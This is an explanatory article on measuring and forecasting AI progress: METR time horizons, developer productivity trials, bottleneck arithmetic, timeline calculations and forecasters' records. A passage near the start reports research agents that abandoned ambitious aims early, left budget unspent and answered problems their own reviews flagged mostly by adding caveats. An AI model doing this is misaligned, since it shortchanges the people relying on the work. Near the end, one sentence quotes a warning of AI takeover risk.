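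Rerunning the same real requests on each new model would separate the effect of better agents from the effect of a changing mix of work. One experiment comes close to this by giving agents questions that human researchers had already spent months on. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a Princeton team worked with the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers, who wrote down their main research questions. The team gave these questions to frontier agents, along with six days and thousands of dollars for AI use and computing. The researchers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

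The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Their own automated reviews had raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

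Two papers are too few to give a success rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. But the failures fit METR's November results, in which models did worse than people at work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist on the Princeton team, told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

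### From more code to more software

The best-known evidence that AI didn't help with real work is now out of date. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR has since tried to repeat the trial with newer models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest these models speed developers up materially, but METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to make the work much faster. That removed some of the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure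 how long each task took.

Some studies measure output instead of timing individual tasks. He and colleagues' study of 802 developers found a 2.09-fold increase in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. That is a little more than one doubling. But pull requests vary in size, and reviewers may reject them, so the count doesn't show how much useful software the developers produced.

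MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Some of the benefit may have gone into better software or programs for private use, which neither releases nor downloads would capture.

### Why a faster step adds so little

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If AI does a share *a* of a process *s* times as fast, and the remaining work takes as long as before, then

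speed of the whole process = 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*).

Suppose AI can help with 80% of the work in a ten-hour project. Even if that part takes no time, the other two hours remain, so the project is only five times as fast.

| Speed of the part AI does (80% of the work) | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 16 times | 4 times |
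| Instantaneous | 5 times |

AI's speed doubles in each row except the last, but the benefit shrinks. Increasing it from 8 times to 16 times makes the whole process only 20% faster. AI capability can therefore keep doubling while its effect on the finished work levels off.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of coding's share of the work behind a software release. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose 1.3-fold, that share was about 36%. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The 2.8 figure reflects a 180% increase, the top of the reported range, so the typical increase may have been smaller, which would imply that coding was a larger share of the work.

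Raising AI's share of the process from 80% to 90% lifts the maximum speed from 5 times the original to 10 times, and a share of 99% lifts it to 100 times. A company could therefore see modest gains for years while AI improves at work it already does, then much larger ones once AI can handle the steps that were delaying the rest. Firms can also reorganise around a bottleneck, for instance by testing several cheap prototypes instead of planning one carefully. But bottlenecks can also get worse. If programmers submit twice as many changes to the same number of reviewers, each change may wait longer.

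OpenAI expects the same pattern in AI research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and computing power may become a tighter limit. By October, its agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. Yet its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the capability index, according to TechRadar. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is at most 17% higher, and the two indices use different benchmarks, so there may be no real difference.

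METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which suggests a larger effect, but the cause is disputed. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of that acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much of the gain came from AI.

Research judgement may be one of the steps that limit OpenAI's progress. Its staff credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Researchers who work on the first stage of training gave more mixed answers about GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November. One credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports, and another said his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

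## What would a doubling every few months imply for timing?

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every three to seven months, then sometime between early 2028 and spring 2030 AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a full working year. Those dates are simple to calculate, but it is much harder to say which task length matters, whether test results carry over to jobs, and how quickly firms would respond.

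### From 16 hours to a working year

The time a steady trend takes to reach a threshold is

time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / starting value).

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.0. April 2026 is the starting point for the dates below.

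| Doubling time | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months (February 2027) | 21 months (January 2028) |
| 4 months | 14 months (June 2027) | 28 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (April 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |

The starting value is a noisy lower bound, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At four months per doubling, year-long tasks would be 32 months away if the starting value is 8.5 hours and 21 months away if it is 55 hours.

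A second estimate can start from press reports that GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, in September 2026. A working year is 5.6 doublings longer. At four months per doubling, the horizon would again reach a working year around August 2028. This agreement is only a loose check, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

### What moves the date

If the doubling time is seven months rather than four, every doubling takes longer, and AI reaches year-long tasks 21 months later. Setting the threshold ten times too low leads to a smaller delay, because it adds only a fixed number of doublings, which take 13 months at four months each.

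| Change in the assumptions | Extra doublings | Delay at 3 months | Delay at 4 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold twice as long | 1.0 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 80% success required, with a horizon four times shorter | 2.0 | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Threshold ten times as long | 3.3 | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| Horizon 33 times shorter in real work | 5.0 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
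| Horizon 100 times shorter in real work | 6.6 | 20 months | 27 months | 47 months |

The last two rows assume that the gap between tests and real work stays the same size. As Naam points out, steady exponential growth closes even a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings. If the gap is widening, however, the horizon in real work has a longer doubling time of its own:

1 / real-work doubling time = 1 / benchmark doubling time − 1 / doubling time of the gap.

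The success rates OpenAI published for its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, doubling every five months. If METR's benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio of METR's horizon to OpenAI's doubles about every 13 months.

| What is growing | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling time | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon, from 40 hours | 5.6 | 3.6 months | May 2028 |
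| Real-work horizon, constant gap | 9.8 | 3.6 months | September 2029 |
| Real-work horizon, widening gap | 9.8 | 5 months | November 2030 |

The widening gap causes a delay 14 months longer than the constant one does. At 80% success, the same OpenAI data imply a 16-minute horizon that doubles every 19 months, which would put year-long tasks about 20 years away. That doubling time is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

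The gap also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the article estimates a horizon a half to a third of METR's, a much smaller gap than OpenAI's data suggest, and reports no sign that it is widening rapidly. At four months per doubling, the easily checked tasks would be about 17 months ahead of METR's trend and the internal ones four to six months behind it.

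A working year may also be the wrong threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones. A team can divide a month-long project, and nearly always should divide a year-long one, even though several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. In the extreme case, she writes, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size.

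An 80-hour horizon is only 2.3 doublings above 16 hours, so at four months per doubling it would arrive in January 2027. Cotra doubts that the division would work completely, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. A horizon of two working months would arrive in autumn 2027, still almost a year before a 2,000-hour horizon. Both dates are for a 50% success rate, and "consistently" implies a higher one.

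### How much warning would there be?

At four months per doubling, a quantity takes about 27 months to reach a threshold from 1% of it, 13 months from 10% and four months from 50%. Most of the warning time therefore passes while the quantity still looks small. One per cent of a 2,000-hour threshold is 20 hours, close to the leading models' level in spring 2026.

The table compares this with slower processes. Its last column gives AI's horizon when each process would have to start in order to finish just as AI reaches year-long tasks.

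| Process | Time needed | Doublings at 4 months | AI's horizon at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year retraining course | 24 months | 6.0 | 31 hours |
| Data centre, from breaking ground to one gigawatt | 25 months | 6.3 | 25 hours |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force (2021–2024) | 39 months | 9.8 | About 2 hours |
| EU data protection regulation, from proposal to application (2012–2018) | 76 months | 19 | 14 seconds |

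Work on a law that took as long as the data protection regulation would have had to start when AI could manage 14-second tasks, and few legislators would have seen a reason to act then. If the doubling time had been seven months, they could have waited until AI could manage tasks of about an hour. Legislatures can move faster in an emergency. The US Congress passed its $2 trillion pandemic relief law in March 2020, about a week after senators published the first draft. But paying out money needs less preparation than supervising a technology, which takes inspectors, technical standards and tests. Lawmakers can save some time by tying duties to a capability instead of a date, so that the rules are already in place when a model reaches that capability.

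Workers who retrain have to choose a course well before they know what AI will be able to do when they finish. Someone who began a two-year course when the horizon was 16 hours would graduate when it was about 1,000 hours, and by then even the choice that had seemed safest might no longer be safe.

The public also sees progress late, because a company may have a model for months before releasing it. If the doubling time is four months, a three-month delay hardly matters to someone who starts preparing at 1% of the threshold, but it takes up most of the time left to someone who waits until 50%.

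### From capability to disruption

A long horizon on software tests doesn't by itself mean that AI can do most jobs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues against reading METR's first paper as a forecast of human-level AI within five years. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 on its 16-point scale of messiness, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The article also warns that AI may improve at different speeds in different kinds of work, just as solar panels have fallen in price faster than wind turbines.

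Even a capable agent has to be affordable. If an agent costs about 3% as much as a human, as Redwood Research estimates, price causes almost no delay. A new capability that started at ten times the human cost would match it in about 11 months if the price of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold a year, or 17 months if it fell 5-fold a year.

Adoption is growing more slowly than capability. In July 2026, 22% of American firms used AI, and at the recent pace that share would reach 44% around November 2028. METR's time horizon would pass a working year at about the same time if it doubled every four months. So when AI could complete year-long software projects, more than half of firms might not use it at all, and many of the others would use it only for small jobs.

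AI's effect on output depends on how many tasks it assists with and how much time it saves on each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it saved 30% of the time on each of them, and all tasks took equally long, the total saving would be 1.7% of working time. A gain of that size, spread over a couple of years, would be hard to detect in national statistics. To save 20% of working time with the same 30% saving per task, AI would have to assist with two thirds of all tasks.

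The effect on jobs also depends on demand. If AI halves the labour needed for a program and customers then order twice as many programs, the number of programmers stays the same. If they order only 20% more, employers need 40% fewer programmers. Horizons don't indicate which is more likely.

### Would the change be abrupt?

One reason to expect abrupt change is that a developer can release a new model to all its customers on the same day. If the model can manage a three-month project, every firm with an account can use it for that immediately, whereas a manufacturer has to build each robot separately. Many firms may also be unable to automate a job because models lack the same skill, so a release that adds it could make the whole job automatable in thousands of firms at once.

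The supply of chips limits how many firms can hand a job over to AI at once. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run. If every firm tried to hand over the same job in the same month, the price of computing would rise and many firms would have to wait.

AI would also reach different fields at different times. If horizons differ a thousandfold between fields and double every four months, the last field would pass a given threshold about 40 months after the first. Sudden changes in single occupations could therefore add up to a gradual change overall. Firms also need time to reorganise, learn to check AI's output and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

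The case for abrupt change is strongest in AI research itself. A laboratory gets its own models first, needs no outside customer to adopt them, and does much work that a computer can score. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Continued acceleration would require the feedback between better AI and faster research to sustain itself without additional computing power, so full automation could come early and still lead to only a limited speed-up.

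### What forecasters expect

Forecasts often differ because they are about different events. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* distinguishes between the arrival of a system with a given ability, the system's effects on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, defines its milestones by what the leading AI company would choose. The automated coder milestone is reached when the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For a superhuman AI researcher, the test is whether the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

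The project's first model used METR's horizons to date the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain in August why they now prefer another method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and small disagreements about whether doublings will shorten lead to very different dates. They favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

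time = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's central values are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The current uplift is a bigger source of doubt. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average in April, while METR's trial found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029.

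The doubling time relies heavily on the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This implied a doubling time of two months, which Lifland and colleagues lengthened to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

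The three forecasters' overall medians for the automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

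METR's report on Anthropic then led the forecasters to revise their timelines again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, calculate that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of progress that fast by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

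| Method in the November update | Superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up |
| Staff reports of AI's help | Mid-2028 | Reported help keeps growing exponentially |
| Automation levels of Anthropic's tasks | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues |
| Extra speed-up per capability point | July or December 2027 | The gain per point keeps rising |
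| Full model, restricted to match METR | February 2027 | METR's estimate is right and automation speeds up progress |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them rely on data from one company. METR would not be surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The February date is also weak because it comes from keeping only the model runs that match an outcome to which the model had given a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong, and a broken model may still give unreliable dates after the runs that failed to match are removed.

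Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* quotes him as seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

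Anthropic has made two kinds of forecast. The more modest one, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), is that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds. This nearly restates the trend, since AI would reach two- and three-week tasks between November 2026 and December 2027 at any doubling time from three to seven months. The bolder one is "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but finds it imprecise and unlikely to come true.

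The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), gets much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

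| Forecast | Event | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No major deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automation of all white-collar work possible | 35–65% before 2028 | No major deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated for this figure |
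| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | The trend holds |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

The second and last rows describe similar events, but their dates are more than 20 years apart. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR's report, but new evidence probably explains only part of the difference. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to improve AI very quickly in every other field. Someone who doubts this would expect a later date, because AI would have to master each occupation separately, including those where it has little data and no quick way to check results.

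### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra's forecast shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. On 14 January 2026, her median prediction for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours. The long-run trend from there gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised that a little in case growth had sped up.

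| Doubling time from Opus 4.5 | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196.5 days (METR's full series) | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 47 hours |
| 89 days (METR's estimate since 2024) | 110 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By 5 March, Cotra was calling her forecast much too conservative, and she guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

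The November reports of roughly 40 hours suggest that her first median was too low by about 0.7 of a doubling, or three months of progress. Her second guess may also be close, because GPT-6 Astra dates from early September, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. According to METR's November report, people at Anthropic still directed the work.

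Other forecasters made the same kind of error. According to Todd, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score in September was 94%. He says he often forecast a point halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster one continued.

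AI company leaders were too optimistic, but by less than their critics thought. Todd finds that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Even so, a forecast that comes true after 18 months has taken three times as long as predicted.

In August Lifland and colleagues judged that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario they wrote. After 16 months, events had reached the point the scenario reached after 11 to 14. If that pace continues, what the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

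That grade, an average pace of 80%, can hide a forecast that was too slow on revenue and far too fast on the work AI could do. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion by Todd's account. But Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. The November claim that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario concerns a third measure and depends on METR's estimate.

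A date that passes without the predicted event is often weak evidence against the forecaster. Suppose one person gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and another gives 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the odds shift towards the second person by a factor of 2.25 (0.9 divided by 0.4), compared with a factor of six towards the first if it does. Given this uncertainty, *AI #194* recommends preparing both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

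Forecasts of the wider economy have needed much less correction. Todd and most of the other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and he finds none. Their forecasts of adoption were somewhat low. They predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a gap of only half a doubling. This record is a good reason to move forecast dates for test results earlier, but much less reason to move the dates for jobs and output by the same amount.
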